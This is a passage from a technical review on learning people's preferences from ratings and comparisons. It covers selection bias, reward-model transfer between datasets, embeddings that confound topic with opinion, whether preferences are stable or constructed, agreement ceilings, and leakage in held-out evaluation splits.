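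The researchers also asked each person to rate ten songs drawn at random from a pool of 1,000. Ratings of four or five stars were many times rarer for these songs than for songs the same people had rated in normal use. In about 1,700 cases, a person rated the same song in both settings, and the two ratings agreed well. The difference therefore came mainly from which songs people had rated rather than from a change in how they rated them.

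Marlin and colleagues estimated from the ratings of 400 users that a listener had a 1.4% chance of rating a song she would give one star, and a 22.5% chance of rating a song she would give five. Part of this gap exists because LaunchCast played people more of what they already liked. At these rates, a listener who would give one star to five times as many songs as she would give five stars would still have about three five-star ratings on record for every one-star rating.

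Selection can distort weights as well as averages. Suppose a listener dislikes most jazz but rates only the songs she loves. The jazz songs she rated are rare exceptions, so a model fitted to her ratings would predict that she likes jazz about as much as anything else.

To measure the effect on predictions, the researchers trained models on roughly 218,000 ratings of self-chosen songs and tested them on 50,000 ratings of random ones. A standard model, which sorts listeners into groups with similar tastes, was off by 1.21 stars on average. Including the estimated selection rates reduced the error to 0.71 stars. This is a best case, because the rates came from ratings of random songs, which few services collect. When the model learned the rates itself, its error was lower than the standard model's but still far above 0.71 stars.

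Making the standard model more flexible improved its fit to the self-chosen songs and slightly worsened its predictions for random ones. The usual test, on held-out ratings of self-chosen items, detects this problem poorly because those ratings have the same bias as the ones used for fitting.

The ratings from this study became Yahoo! R3, a public dataset that researchers still use. *BPL* (Kang, Lian and colleagues, 2025) uses three datasets, including Yahoo! R3, to compare predictions for items that users had chosen with predictions for items shown at random. Standard training did well on the chosen items and poorly on the random ones, while a recent method for correcting selection bias did the reverse.

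Such methods often weight each rating by the inverse of its chance of being in the data. With the LaunchCast rates, a one-star rating would count sixteen times as much as a five-star one. That may be tolerable with 200,000 ratings, but with forty, a couple of unusual ones could decide the result.

Kang and colleagues also estimated how similar each unrated user-item pair was to the rated pairs. The correction greatly reduced errors on the least similar pairs but made predictions considerably worse on the most similar ones. A model's accuracy on unrated examples therefore depends on which ones it is tested on.

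Their own method, which they report does well on both tests, starts from a general bound on a model's error over all pairs:

$$\epsilon_{all} \le \epsilon_{rated} + \lambda_0 \left( \tfrac{1}{2} D + \epsilon^{*} \right)$$

Here $\lambda_0$ is the share of pairs that have no rating, and $\epsilon^{*}$ is the lowest sum of error on rated pairs and error on unrated pairs that a single predictor can achieve. $D$ measures how different the rated and unrated pairs are. Any two predictors of the kind the analyst is fitting disagree at some rate on the rated pairs and at some rate on the unrated pairs, and $D$ is twice the largest gap between those rates that any two such predictors can produce.

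In the summary example, the weights $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 2)$ pick the same winner in every rated pair and opposite winners in every new pair, so $D$ has its maximum value of 2. If almost all pairs are unrated, the bound allows almost any error, however well the model fits the ratings. But the bound describes only the worst case, and real errors may be much smaller.

### From one preference dataset to another

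Developers face the same issue when they train a reward model on one dataset and use it on other material. They also tend to select the replies with the highest scores, which can be unlike anything that people rated. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured the loss in performance using three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. They trained each model on one dataset, then tested it on held-out comparisons from that dataset and on the other two in the same category.

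In one set-up, a small model learns from a dataset's original labels and then labels further comparisons to train a larger model. With the simplest version of this training, the larger models scored below large models trained on the tested dataset's original labels. The gap averaged 1.0 percentage points on the dataset they were trained on and 6.4 points on the others. Replacing the small model's labels with the original ones would have recovered only about 1.2 of the 6.4 points, so most of the loss came from moving between datasets.

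Transfer also varied widely between pairs of datasets. Le and colleagues tried to improve it by adding a penalty when the larger model's internal states drift from their values before training. This works rather like a ridge penalty that pulls towards the original network instead of towards zero. On average, the penalty reduced the shortfall on other datasets from 6.4 points to 5.5. Even so, one model trained on HelpSteer3 beat its small teacher by 4.7 points on UltraFeedback but trailed it by 2.6 points on Anthropic's helpfulness data.

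The shortfall is only five or six points, so much of what these models learned about helpfulness probably did carry over. Le and colleagues acknowledge that their datasets differ in prompts, reply styles, rating procedures and standards all at once, so the shortfall may come partly from raters who wanted different things, and not only from a narrow choice of items.

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests whether reward models adjust when the request changes, which is more demanding. Its benchmark has 1,097 cases, each with four replies in different styles. Language models wrote the replies to match set levels of formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure, then wrote a new prompt for each reply, designed to make that reply the best of the four. In a case about armed robbery, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition and another for an explanation suited to a safety workshop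 for teenagers.

The best of 24 reward models picked the intended reply from four options 49.27% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. On pairs of replies, the best score was 69.97%, compared with 50% for guessing. Zhou and Li also worded each prompt in three ways and checked whether a model ranked the four replies identically each time. The best model at picking from four, a large language model asked to rank all the replies at once, ranked them consistently in only 16.34% of cases. A much smaller model built to score replies picked the intended reply almost as often and ranked the replies consistently in 57.95% of cases.

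This is roughly what sceptics would expect. If most training pairs contain one reply that nearly everyone would prefer, they offer little evidence about when a terse reply is better than a chatty one. But Zhou and Li did not vary the training data, so the benchmark can't confirm that explanation. The benchmark also involves no human choices. The correct answer is whichever reply a language model was shown when it wrote the prompt, although people inspected a fifth of the cases. All the models tested have open weights, and the newest date from late 2025, so current systems may score higher.

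### Embeddings that record topic better than agreement

Features can also be confounded inside an embedding. Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026), in *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*, examine a common shortcut on platforms for public debate, which is to assume that people will agree with statements whose embeddings lie close to that of their own statement. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two embeddings. Let $a$ be a participant's own statement, $p$ a statement she rated higher and $n$ one she rated lower. The difference in similarity splits into two parts:

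$$s(a, p) - s(a, n) = \Delta_S + \Delta_T$$

$\Delta_S$ comes from the directions in the embedding that represent stance and values, and $\Delta_T$ from everything else, such as topic, wording and style. Cosine similarity adds them with equal weight. In ordinary debate this can work reasonably well, because people who agree often use similar words.

On data from 1,462 participants in eleven debates, four standard embedding models gave the preferred statement the higher similarity in 58% to 65% of cases. To make opinion and wording conflict, the researchers then had GPT-4o write two versions of participants' statements, one that kept the opinion but changed the wording and one that reversed the opinion but kept most of the wording. On 875 of these cases, the best model scored 48%, about the same as guessing, and the other three scored 27%, 8% and 6%. Most of the models' apparent success on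 real debates therefore came from wording and topic.

These cases are deliberately hard, and Blair and colleagues think they are rare in natural text. If they are right, a few dozen ratings of natural text would contain little evidence about whether a person responds to an opinion or to the way someone expresses it.

### Varied items and better features

Optimists can reply that this is a reason to choose items well. In the summary example, an analyst who suspects that length is a proxy for figures can ask about ten pairs in which the summary with more figures is the shorter one. There is a probability above 99% that a reader with weights $(2, 0)$ will prefer the summary with more figures in most of those pairs. This agrees with Ge and colleagues' result that recovering someone's weights becomes feasible once the analyst can choose the pairs.

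Better features help too. Blair and colleagues trained the embedding models on synthetic cases in which wording and opinion conflict, using topics collected separately from the eleven debates. The best model rose from 48% to 80% on the hard cases and from 65.2% to 68.6% on real preferences. The gain on real preferences is more meaningful, because no participant rated the hard cases. The training was less effective for two of the other models, which scored only 33% and 27% on the hard cases afterwards.

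A simpler remedy worked better where participants' votes on a topic were available. The researchers left the embedding unchanged and used the votes to learn a projection for each debate, consisting of twenty weighted sums of the embedding's coordinates. They predicted that people would prefer statements closer to their own after the projection. These predictions were correct for 77.6% of real preferences and 81.1% of hard cases, even though the projection was not trained on any hard cases. The projection outperformed the retrained model once it had about fifty labelled comparisons per debate.

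That last result counts against the strongest version of the sceptical view. Ordinary votes were enough to separate opinion from wording, so the two were not completely confounded in the debates, and the original embedding already contained the information needed to tell them apart. But everyone in a debate shares the same projection. The fifty comparisons establish which directions matter for a topic, and each person's position comes from what she wrote.

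Choosing items well is harder when there are many features. Ten features form 45 pairs, any of which may be correlated in the items, and an analyst can only choose items to separate correlated features if she has noticed the correlation. If the features are unnamed coordinates of an embedding, she may not know what kind of item to look for. Named dimensions make this easier, but they can still overlap, as those that Wojtowicz and colleagues built for chatbot replies did heavily.

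Variety can also create new confounds. Community Alignment's replies were diverse by design, which let researchers measure preferences that were barely detectable in PRISM. But this diversity also put sustainability into replies to people who hadn't asked about it, which produced the misleading 34-point penalty. To find out how much these raters care about sustainability, an analyst would also need prompts where it is relevant and replies that differ in how well they address it.

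## The case that people have no fixed priorities to recover

Optimists and sceptics disagree about whether a reader's ratings of news summaries reveal how much weight she gives to different aspects of meaning, but both assume that she has these weights before she rates anything. Other researchers doubt this. They think she works out what matters partly while answering, based on what the question, the alternatives and the circumstances that day bring to mind. A different question would then produce different weights, and choosing better examples for her to rate would not bring the analyst closer to her true weights if she has no fixed weights to find.

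### Weights that depend on the question

Slovic (1995) gathers the classic evidence for this view in *The construction of preference*. He opens with an old joke about three baseball umpires. The first calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says they are nothing until he calls them. Slovic thinks research on choice supports the third umpire's view, with people constructing their preferences when they are asked to choose.

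Lichtenstein and Slovic ran an experiment on the floor of a Las Vegas casino in which people chose between two bets and later named the lowest price they would accept for each. The safer bet gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The long shot gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both bets are worth 9 chips on average, and people chose them about equally often. Yet 87% of those who chose the safer bet priced the long shot higher.

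People seem to give more weight to probabilities when they choose between bets, and more weight to amounts of money when they set a price on each bet. Slovic suggests that naming a sum of money draws attention to the sums in the bet. Economists tried to eliminate the effect with larger stakes and clearer instructions, and mostly failed. But it disappeared in experimental markets that combined repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

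The same thing happens without gambling. When people chose between two road safety programmes, 67% picked the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other groups saw the programmes with one figure missing and filled in the value that would make the two equally attractive. Their answers implied that only 4% would pick the programme that saved more lives. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic concluded that people give the most important attribute more weight when they choose than when they make a numerical trade-off.

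If the news reader cares most about figures, her picks may give them more weight than her scores out of ten would. An optimist can fit separate weights for picks and scores, but then has to say which set a developer should use when an AI system writes a summary.

Slovic limits the claim to choices that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, homes and surgical treatments. Someone who has watched action films for thirty years probably doesn't work out each time whether she likes them. But many of the judgements that AI developers collect are unfamiliar. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) applies the argument to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training for which developers build reward models.

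Ghafouri and colleagues argue that some ratings are non-attitudes, answers people give to be cooperative when they have no opinion. A rater who scores a routine greeting very differently on two occasions is probably giving non-attitudes. Other ratings reflect preferences the rater constructs on the spot. These contain some information about what she cares about but carry over poorly to new contexts. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many ratings are genuine, particularly where one reply is clearly better, and expect the most trouble with questions about values.

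When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Removing any raters can flip a narrow majority, so that figure alone proves little. But average ratings also moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale, and the researchers report that the inconsistency is skewed in particular directions. If so, adding more raters would not cancel it out.

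In interviews for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), people reasoned aloud about which of two patients should receive a kidney, and four of them changed their minds about whether a feature was relevant. One came to treat the hours a patient could work after the transplant as a sign of quality of life. A single weight on working hours would average that person's earlier and later views.

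### How a third option changes a choice

The alternatives on offer can affect people's choices as much as the question does. De Peuter and colleagues illustrate this with two sightseeing trips, one to Paris and one to London, both with free coffee. Suppose 70% of people prefer Paris and 30% prefer London. The organisers then add a third trip, identical to the London one but without the coffee, and 40% now choose London with coffee.

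The Bradley-Terry formula can't produce this result. For several options with utilities $u_1, \dots, u_n$, it becomes

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{u_i}}{\sum_j e^{u_j}}$$

Adding an option increases the denominator, so every existing option loses share. London could fall below 30% but not rise above it. The percentages in the example are invented, but experimenters have found effects like the one it describes in groups and within individuals, and some have concluded that people have no stable preferences.

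De Peuter and colleagues explain the effect with stable preferences. In the cognitive model they build on, a person has a fixed utility for each option but only a noisy estimate of it. She also compares the options feature by feature, with occasional mistakes, and chooses the option with the highest expected utility given both kinds of evidence. London with coffee clearly beats London without it, while its comparison with Paris is unclear. Because she is unsure of her estimates, the clear win gives her a reason to rate London with coffee more highly, so the third trip changes her choice without changing her utilities.

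Computing this model exactly takes too long to be practical, so the researchers trained neural networks to approximate it. They also made a version in which the weights themselves shift with the options on display:

$$w' = w + A\,\bar{x}$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the average of the options' features, and $A$ is a table of numbers, estimated from data, that sets how much each feature's average changes each weight.

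On held-out choices, the version with shifting weights had 6.5% lower loss than Bradley-Terry for hotels, 4.5% lower for the compactness of voting districts and 4.4% lower for rented homes. For cars, an older model that has shifting weights but no theory of how people compare options did best, with 1.7% lower loss. These gains are modest, even though the hotel and rental data came from options designed to provoke context effects.

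The effect on the recovered utilities was much larger. For voting districts, De Peuter and colleagues compared the ranking implied by each fitted model with rankings that other participants made directly. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, Bradley-Terry scored 0.16 and the cognitive model without shifting weights scored 0.62. Yet the cognitive model's loss on held-out choices was only 1.8% lower than Bradley-Terry's. The comparison covers only six sets of districts and depends on prior assumptions the researchers chose. Still, it suggests that a wrong account of how people choose can distort the weights while barely affecting predictions.

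The cognitive model also helped when data were scarce. The researchers picked 25 informative questions per person from the records of 75 people who had judged rented homes, then predicted each person's remaining choices. Both versions of their model predicted significantly better than Bradley-Terry from the first question on. More recent models, such as *DeepHalo* (2026), use neural networks to learn how the set of options affects choices.

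If the rule by which context changes the weights is stable, an analyst can estimate it along with the weights. Context effects are therefore evidence against the simple model with one fixed $w$, but they don't show that there is nothing to recover. With ten features, however, $A$ adds a hundred parameters. That is too many to estimate from one person's few dozen ratings, so the analyst would have to estimate them from many people's ratings together.

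### Asking the same question again

The simplest way to look for unstable priorities is to ask the same question more than once. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. Each session had 60 pairs of patients, and participants could complete up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of their features shuffled to make the repetition harder to notice. In the second, larger study, these six pairs appeared twice per session.

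Of the 82 people who signed up for that study, 52 gave enough answers for analysis. They departed from their own usual answer 1% of the time or less on three easy pairs, where almost everyone chose the same patient, and 12% to 14% of the time on three controversial pairs. Only five of the 52 never changed an answer on any of the six pairs. In the first study, which analyzed 19 people, the rate was about 10% on the one pair that turned out to be controversial.

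These percentages understate how often two answers differ, because they count only departures from a person's more frequent answer. Someone who gives her usual answer 86% of the time will give the same answer on two randomly chosen occasions about 76% of the time, since $0.86^2 + 0.14^2 \approx 0.76$. Haste doesn't seem to explain the inconsistency, since on the controversial pairs people took longer over the answers that departed from their usual one.

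Retests of AI outputs have been smaller. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two replies to a question from their own ChatGPT history, only one of which drew on facts about them. Ten people repeated 75 of their comparisons three days later and favoured the same reply 68.0% of the time. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called a reply "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better". They could answer "about the same", which counted as a change, so a forced choice might have given higher figures.

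In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), one annotator rated some images again after six months. The two sets of ratings had a weighted kappa of 0.54, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers attribute the inconsistencies to the annotator having become more sensitive to errors in what the images depicted. If they are right, the annotator's priorities did change, though this is evidence from only one person.

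Judgements of similarity look steadier. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated on five-point scales how alike two AI replies were in form, in meaning and overall. When they saw a pair again later, in reverse order, every new rating fell within one point of the old one. Two different raters were within one point of each other on meaning 81.5% of the time. This is a loose standard, since two ratings picked at random would meet it 52% of the time. Still, the results suggest that part of the disagreement between raters comes from stable differences in how they judge meaning.

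### The agreement ceiling

An analyst can estimate the agreement ceiling, the highest accuracy that any model could reach, from how often people repeat their answers. Suppose that on every comparison the reader gives her usual answer with probability $p$, independently each time. The best possible model always predicts the usual answer and is right with probability $p$. The analyst can't observe $p$ directly, but can observe how often two answers to the same comparison agree. If they agree 75% of the time,

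$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.75 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = \frac{1 + \sqrt{2 \times 0.75 - 1}}{2} \approx 0.85$$

The ceiling is therefore about 85%. A model that is right 75% of the time has gained 25 of the 35 points possible over guessing, or about 71%.

This assumes that all comparisons are equally hard. Suppose instead that the reader always gives the same answer to half of them and answers the other half at random. Two answers to the same comparison still match 75% of the time on average, but the ceiling is now 75%, so the same model cannot improve. For any mixture of easy and hard comparisons, the ceiling lies between the agreement rate and the figure from the formula.

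For the "much better" comparisons in the memory study, the 73.9% agreement puts the ceiling on prediction accuracy between 74% and 85%. The researchers' own model predicted such comparisons with 72.8% accuracy for people it had not been fitted to, so it may have achieved anywhere from two thirds to nearly all of the possible gain over chance. Even that range is too narrow, because the agreement rate comes from 46 repeated comparisons and has a margin of error of about 13 points.

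An agreement rate also depends on which comparisons people judge, so a ceiling measured on one set of comparisons can't be applied to another. In *TaP* (2025), different people judging the same pairs of AI replies agreed with each other nearly 80% of the time, more often than the ten people in the memory study agreed with themselves. The memory study probably contained more close calls, because both replies in each pair came from the same language model, while those in *TaP* came from two different models.

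Most ceilings are estimated from agreement between people, which an analyst can measure without a second session. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, studied whether the model that predicts best is also the right one, and needed a ceiling to make their simulated judges as variable as real ones. They used odd-one-out judgements that 30 people had made on the same 1,000 triplets from THINGS, the collection of object photographs that Zheng and colleagues also used. In 67.8% of cases, a person's answer matched the majority answer of the other 29, which is close to the ceiling that Zheng and colleagues found.

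A model that gives everyone the same answer can't be right much more often than people agree with each other, but a personal model might be. Suppose half of all readers always pick the summary with more figures and the other half always pick the one with more causes. Two readers chosen at random agree half the time, so a group-average model can do no better than chance. A personal model could be right every time, because each reader's choices are consistent. The ceiling for a personal model is therefore the person's agreement with herself, and comparing it with the group ceiling shows how much a personal model could add.

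Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* shows the limits of preference data collected without a retest. Prolific, which recruits people for online studies, had more than 23,000 people in Britain and the United States talk to two anonymous AI models at a time and compare them. The company reports, with data through June 2026, that its best predictive models pick the winner about 66% of the time. Adding information about the individual rater didn't help.

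Explanations from a language model did not improve accuracy either. Prolific showed a model the outcomes of choices and had it explain them, turned the explanations into features, and then scored those features again with the outcomes hidden. Accuracy fell by 1.4 points. This result also weakens the case for the 21 categories of Vodrahalli and colleagues, which came from GPT-4o's explanations of choices whose outcomes it was given.

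Prolific describes 66% accuracy as a ceiling, but acknowledges that the rest could be either signal it can't yet extract or variation within each person, and that it hasn't run the retest needed to tell. It sees some support for the ceiling in the finding that a single factor explains 65% of the variance in people's ratings. But a share of variance and a share of correct predictions measure different things, so the similarity between the two figures means little. A retest would be more informative, because the ceiling can't be lower than the rate at which people repeat their answers. If raters repeated more than 66% of their choices, better predictions would be possible.

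### Noise or changing weights

A reader can change her answer without changing her priorities. The reader whose weights on figures and causes are always 1.2 and 0.8 picks summary $a$ in the worked case 60% of the time, so if she judges that case twice, her answers agree only 52% of the time. An analyst could still estimate her weights well from enough comparisons.

If people have fixed weights and some noise, their answers should also change mostly on close calls. Boerstler and colleagues fitted weights for each participant and used them to score the patients in each pair. On the controversial pairs, people were more consistent when the two patients' scores were further apart (a correlation of 0.43). The fit included the repeated answers, which may explain a little of this correlation.

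Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session, then compared the models' predictions over every possible pair of patients. In the second study, models of the same person from different sessions agreed on 80% of pairs. Models fitted to an imaginary participant who followed a fixed rule agreed on 89%. They take the gap as evidence that people change how they decide from one session to the next.

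But the imaginary participant never made a mistake. A participant with fixed weights who sometimes made mistakes would also produce models that agree less than 89% of the time, and how much less would depend on how often she made them. A fairer baseline would simulate participants with fixed weights and a realistic amount of noise.

Models of different people agreed on 73% of pairs, only about six points below models of the same person. This seems to suggest that people differ from themselves nearly as much as they differ from others. But the comparison probably understates how consistent people are, because having less data makes models less alike. The models of the same person used one session each, while the models of different people each used all of one participant's sessions.

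Repeating questions both within and across sessions can distinguish the two explanations. Suppose one reader has fixed weights and picks summary $a$ with probability 0.6 every time. Another reader's weights change from day to day, so she picks $a$ with probability 0.9 on half the days and 0.3 on the others. Both pick $a$ 60% of the time overall.

| Reader | Two answers on the same day agree | Two answers on different days agree |
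|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | 52% | 52% |
| Weights that change daily | 70% | 52% |

If a reader's answers agree more within a day than between days, either something about her changed between days or she remembered what she had said earlier the same day. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) uses this kind of design for kidney decisions. The same six scenarios appear twice in each of up to five sessions, and 404 people completed at least three sessions.

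Ghafouri and colleagues point out that repeating a question may not reveal how much the answers depend on the way it is asked. A rater who takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will give the same answers every time, although she would answer differently if the question asked about emotional support. To catch this, an analyst has to change the wording, the order or the form of the answer, as well as asking on a different day. Some of the people who chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the long shot did the same when asked again. Their choices and their prices would each have passed a retest, even though the two reflected different weights.

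## Which examples to hold out, and how many

An example can be unrated in several ways. The reader of news summaries may have judged two summaries before but never compared them with each other, or she may never have seen either one. Both may be about a subject she has never rated, or somebody else may be judging them. A model can predict the first kind of judgement well and the others badly, so a claim that learned weights carry over means little until we know which judgements the analyst held out.

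### Four kinds of unseen example

| Held-out judgements | In the summary example | What success shows |
|---|---|---|
| New comparisons of old items | Two summaries the reader has judged before, but never against each other | The model has captured which of the rated summaries she likes |
| New items | Two summaries that appear in none of her training comparisons | The features and weights predict her judgements of similar material |
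| New topics | Summaries of sports reports, after training on politics and business | Her weights stay much the same when the subject changes |
| New raters | The picks of somebody who supplied no training data | Different people have similar priorities |

The tests usually get harder from top to bottom, but the last one doesn't always fit that order. If nearly everybody prefers accurate summaries, predicting a new rater may be easier than predicting a familiar rater on a new topic. Success with new raters doesn't show whether the model has captured what is particular to any one person.

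The studies described so far used different tests. Peterson and colleagues held out pairs of animal pictures in one test and applied weights learned from fruit to animals in another. Richie and colleagues left whole items out of the fitting. Zemla and Castro used new raters with old comparisons.

Wojtowicz and colleagues' film experiment falls between the first test and the second. If every pair were drawn at random from the 100 films, just over half of the held-out pairs would share at least one film with the same person's other nineteen pairs, and about one in ten would share both.

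### How familiar items get into the test set

Suppose the reader compares every pair of twenty summaries of the same article, which makes $20 \times 19 / 2 = 190$ pairs. The analyst picks a fifth of them at random, 38 pairs, as the test set and fits a model to the other 152. Each summary appears in 19 pairs, so it would be new to the model only if all 19 landed in the test set, and the chance of that is far below one in a trillion.

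Rating fewer pairs does little to keep the summaries in test pairs out of the training data. If the reader judges only forty of the 190 pairs and the analyst holds out eight of those, each summary in a test pair still has about a 97% chance of appearing in the training data.

To test the model on new items, the analyst has to hold out summaries instead of pairs. Holding out five of the twenty leaves 105 pairs among the other fifteen for training. Another 75 pairs combine a training summary with a held-out one, and only 10 consist of two held-out summaries. The 75 mixed pairs can't be used for training, because the held-out summaries would then no longer be new. So the analyst gives up 39% of the judgements to get ten test pairs in which both summaries are new.

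### A check with item scores

The original Bradley-Terry model, with one score per summary and no features, is a good way to find out how much this kind of leak matters. The table shows roughly how often the scores alone would predict the reader's picks if she always followed a single ranking of the twenty summaries.

| Test pairs | Number | Accuracy of item scores |
|---|---|---|
| A random fifth of all pairs | 38 | 95% |
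| One familiar summary and one new one | 75 | 73% |
| Two new summaries | 10 | 50% |

On the random split, the scores fail mainly on pairs of summaries next to each other in her ranking, because no other comparison shows which of the two she prefers. They do fairly well on mixed pairs, where one summary is new, because a summary she preferred in most comparisons will probably be preferred to the new one too. When both summaries are new, neither has a score, so the model does no better than chance.

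Giving the model features doesn't remove the problem. Stack the features of the twenty summaries in a table $F$ with twenty rows and 4,096 columns. Unless one summary's embedding happens to be a weighted sum of the others, the equation

$$F w = s$$

has a solution for every possible list of scores $s$. A model with 4,096 weights can therefore store an arbitrary score for each summary, just as the model without features does. The ridge penalty makes some lists of scores more costly than others but doesn't rule any out. Ten named dimensions can't reproduce every list of twenty scores, which is one more reason to prefer them, though they can still store part of one.

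The check should be standard because it takes a few lines of code and no new data. The analyst fits item scores to the same training comparisons as the main model and tests both on the same held-out comparisons. If the item scores do nearly as well as the main model on a random split, the main model's accuracy there is no evidence that it has learned anything about meaning. On new items, the scores should be right half the time on average. Much higher accuracy suggests that the split is faulty, perhaps because the same summary appears under two names.

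It could also be luck, since someone guessing on ten pairs gets seven or more right 17% of the time. The analyst can reduce the role of luck by dividing the twenty summaries into four groups of five and holding out each group in turn, which gives forty wholly new pairs.

In *Interaction Concordance Index*, Pahikkala, Numminen and colleagues (2025) prove a more general result about drugs and the proteins they target. Suppose a learning method has only the names of the drugs, and two of them appear nowhere in the training data. Swapping their names would leave the training data unchanged, so the method has no basis for treating the two differently. So without features such as chemical structure, no method can beat guessing on average at predicting which drug suits which target unusually well, unless both the drug and the target appear in the training data. In their experiments, some methods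 still seemed to beat guessing when the test set was small.

The result also applies to the fourth test if we replace drugs with raters and targets with summaries. A model with no ratings from a new rater and no other information about her can predict only what people in general would choose.

### Random splits in biology

Biologists have documented this problem in detail, because many of their predictions are also about pairs. Park and Marcotte (2012), in *A flaw in the typical evaluation scheme for pair-input computational predictions*, studied methods that predict whether two proteins interact. They sorted test pairs into three classes by whether both, one or neither of the proteins appeared in the training data. Seven methods with quite different algorithms all showed significant differences in performance between the three classes, and the differences were often large.

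When Park and Marcotte split their yeast and human data at random, as most researchers did, both proteins were familiar in more than 99% of the test pairs. But biologists might want to predict any of the about 241 million protein pairs that human genes allow. If a protein counts as familiar when it has a well-established interaction on record, both proteins are familiar in only 19.2% of those pairs, one in 49.2%, and neither in 31.6%. The usual test therefore measured performance almost entirely on the least common of these three kinds of pair.

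A method can score much lower on proteins that weren't in its training data. *Predicting protein-protein interactions via multivariate mutual information of protein sequences* tests a later method on the same yeast data. It reports the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a method scores a real interaction above a non-interaction, so 0.5 means guessing. The method reached 0.82 in ordinary cross-validation and also on pairs where both proteins were in the training data, but 0.62 when one protein was new and 0.61 when both were.

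Park and Marcotte recommend reporting results for each class separately. They add that a random split is fine for anyone who only wants to make predictions about pairs of familiar proteins. The same applies to preferences. A random split is enough, for example, for a newspaper that wants to rank twenty existing summaries for a reader who has already compared some of them.

More than a decade later, random splits are still common. Ahmadian, Paoli and Montazeri (2026), in *Reliable evaluation and learning in multi-input biological association prediction*, built a baseline much like item scores. It uses only the share of each drug's or protein's known pairs that are positive. One version used only the protein's share, whatever the drug, yet it performed about as well as sophisticated models on conventional tests. Using a different accuracy measure didn't reveal the problem.

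Ahmadian and colleagues then built test sets in which each drug and each protein appeared in about as many positive pairs as negative ones. The baselines' performance fell close to chance, and that of MIDTI, a leading model for predicting drug targets, dropped sharply towards their level. The drop was smaller in a second task, predicting whether two drugs work better together on a type of cancer cell, because the data were already more balanced.

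They prefer balanced test sets to item-disjoint splits, partly because disjoint splits waste so much data. The waste grows when each judgement involves more items. Twenty objects make 1,140 odd-one-out triplets. Holding out five objects leaves 455 triplets for training and 10 wholly new ones for testing, while the other 675 (59%) mix old and new objects and go unused. A disjoint split can also fail to make the test items truly new, because a held-out protein may closely resemble one in the training set. The same would happen with news if two newspapers ran the same agency report with a few words changed, and one version was used for training and the other for testing.

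Balancing each summary's wins and losses doesn't work for one consistent reader's picks, though, because the summary she ranks highest in any set of comparisons wins every time. Balancing becomes possible when the right answer depends on something else, such as the rater or the prompt. In Zhou and Li's benchmark, for example, each of the four replies in a case is the best answer to one of the prompts, so a model that gave each reply a fixed score would be right a quarter of the time.

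Ahmadian and colleagues also accept that a protein's high share of positive pairs can be real information, because some proteins do bind to many drugs. Some summaries are likewise better than others, and a model should use this where it can. Ahmadian and colleagues recommend balanced tests in addition to the usual ones.

Performance doesn't always drop on new items. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2016), in *Uncover miRNA-Disease Association by Exploiting Global Network Similarity*, predicted which small RNA molecules play a part in which diseases. The area under the curve was 0.8450 when they left out one known link at a time, and 0.8449 when they removed all of a molecule's known links. Their method used similarity scores between molecules, so it could draw on what was known about molecules similar to the new one. It did worse on diseases with no known links, which Chen and colleagues attribute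 to the diseases having little in common.

Optimists would hope for this result with good features, but the similarity scores seem to draw on which diseases each molecule is already linked to. If so, removing the links from the training data did not make the molecule entirely new. Embeddings could have a similar problem if a developer trained the network on ratings of the same items that an analyst later holds out.

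### Held-out triplets and held-out photographs

Attarian, Roads and Mozer (2020) ran the first two tests on the same data in *Transforming Neural Network Visual Representations to Predict Human Judgments of Similarity*, an early study of similarity judgements. They used 208 photographs of birds, thirteen of each of sixteen species, from four families. In the simplest trials, people saw a query photograph and two reference photographs, and chose the reference more similar to the query. In other trials, they chose the two most similar of eight references. Each of these trials counts as twelve triplets, because people judged each of the two chosen references more similar to the query than each of the six others. The whole set had 112,784 triplets.

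The features were the 4,096 numbers that VGG16, an image classifier from the 2010s, produces for each photograph. The similarity between query $q$ and reference $r$ was

$$s_{qr} = f(q)^\top W f(r)$$

and the difference between two such similarities went into the usual logistic formula. Here $W$ is a square table of weights. If only its diagonal is filled, the formula is the weighted product that Peterson and colleagues used. Filling the whole table also allows every feature of one photograph to combine with every feature of the other. It makes the similarity depend on which photograph is the query, too, so a sparrow can be more similar to a warbler than the warbler is to the sparrow.

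On held-out triplets, the unweighted features predicted 67.8% of choices, and Peterson and colleagues' method predicted 78.0%. Attarian and colleagues gave that method an advantage by tuning its ridge penalty on the test data, but the full table still did better, at 90.3%. At its largest, the full table had nearly 185 weights per training triplet, and Attarian and colleagues were surprised that accuracy on held-out triplets didn't fall as the number of weights grew.

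The leak may explain part of this. Each training set had about 90,000 triplets, so each photograph appeared about 1,300 times on average. The 208 photographs make 43,056 ordered pairs of query and reference, and with 4,096 features per photograph, the full table can assign almost any similarity to each pair separately. It could have predicted many held-out triplets by storing how similar people find these particular photographs. Trials with eight references may have made this easier, because each one yields twelve triplets. Unless all twelve stay on the same side of the split, the model trains on part of an answer and is tested on the rest.

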